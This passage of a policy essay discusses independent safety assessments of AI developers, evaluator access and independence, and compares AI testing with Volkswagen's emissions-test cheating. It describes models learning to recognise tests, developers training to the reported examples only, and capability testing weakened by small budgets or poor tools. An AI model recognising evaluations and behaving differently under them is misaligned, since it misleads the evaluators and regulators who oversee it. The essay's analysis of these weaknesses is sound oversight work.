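Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

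This is a reasonable argument, and a similar one applies to hazardous details in biology. It also suits Anthropic commercially, as McCandlish acknowledged. One remedy is to give the full report to someone who must keep it confidential. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A government regulator would be more independent of the company and would have less to lose from an unwelcome result.

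Deep assessments also take a lot of skilled work. METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about 138 working days, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). By contrast, the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, or at most 18 working days between them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

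If six developers each had an assessment like Anthropic's twice a year, the work would occupy about seven people full time. A large developer could easily afford its share, but few people have the skills. An eleven-week assessment also would not fit between finishing a model and releasing it, so evaluators would have to start during development.

Evaluators also need developers to invite them back. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. Refusing a fee removes one reason to be lenient, but both evaluators still depend on the companies for access. Transluce hopes to begin a fuller assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, but the two haven't settled the details. An evaluator in that position might soften a harsh finding without being asked. Illinois's law requires an audit, but the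 developer still hires the auditor.

Employees may be wary of talking to outsiders too. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report, says that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

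*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. However, a developer could use the time to train the model to handle only the examples in the report, leaving the underlying problem in place. The evaluator would need to test again with new examples before accepting the fix.

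### Volkswagen and the road test

In a well-documented case, carmakers beat a fixed emissions test. Regulators used to measure exhaust in a laboratory, where a car on rollers followed a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only when it detected the test.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in diesel cars and drove them on American roads. They reported in May 2014 that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in the laboratory. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted using software to cheat the laboratory tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

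The gap in Europe extended beyond Volkswagen. In 2014 the ICCT found that modern diesels from several manufacturers emitted on average roughly 560 milligrams per kilometre, about seven times the European limit of 80. A manufacturer could produce much of this gap without software to detect the test, by tuning an engine for the laboratory's narrow range of conditions. A developer could similarly tune a model to a fixed benchmark.

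From September 2017, the EU also required new types of car to pass a test on the road, which was harder to recognise and prepare for than the laboratory test. The road limit was 2.1 times the laboratory limit at first (168 milligrams) and 1.5 times from 2020 (120 milligrams). The change reduced pollution. In 2019, the German motoring club ADAC tested cars and found that diesels approved under the first version of the road rules emitted about three-quarters less nitrogen oxide on average than earlier diesels built to the same 80-milligram laboratory limit.

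AI testers can copy part of this. OpenAI did something similar when it had Sol take over requests that people had made to an earlier model. But no instrument measures the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon in the way that portable instruments measured the pollutant itself. A road test also measures ordinary driving, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to find the most help a determined attacker could get. Testers could watch millions of ordinary conversations and easily miss an ability that hardly anyone asks the model to use.

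The researchers in West Virginia didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because they could get hold of the cars. Outsiders can buy access to a released model, but not to an unreleased one or a helpful-only version. Volkswagen's engineers also had to write the software that recognised the test, which left evidence for investigators to find, but a model can learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

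### When the procedure becomes the target

The European road test still specifies the length of the trip and a range of temperatures and altitudes, so a manufacturer gains most by keeping emissions low within those limits. A detailed law on AI testing would have the same weakness. If it required 50 million tokens per attempt, developers would have good reason to use exactly that many, even when a longer run would show much more.

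The EU Code avoids this problem by setting its standard at the state of the art, which improves as testers find better methods. But nobody can say precisely when a developer has broken the rule. To fine a company for under-elicitation, the Commission would probably have to show that better methods existed and that the company should have used them. Developers also do much of the testing themselves, so if they all tested lightly, light testing could count as the state of the art.

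A rule could instead require developers to keep raising the budget until a further doubling hardly changed the score, and to report the score as a lower bound if it was still rising. The rule would adapt to each new model without fixing a number in advance. A developer could still meet it with a small budget by giving the model such poor tools that extra tokens were useless. The AI Office could expose that by repeating the test with better tools under Article 92.
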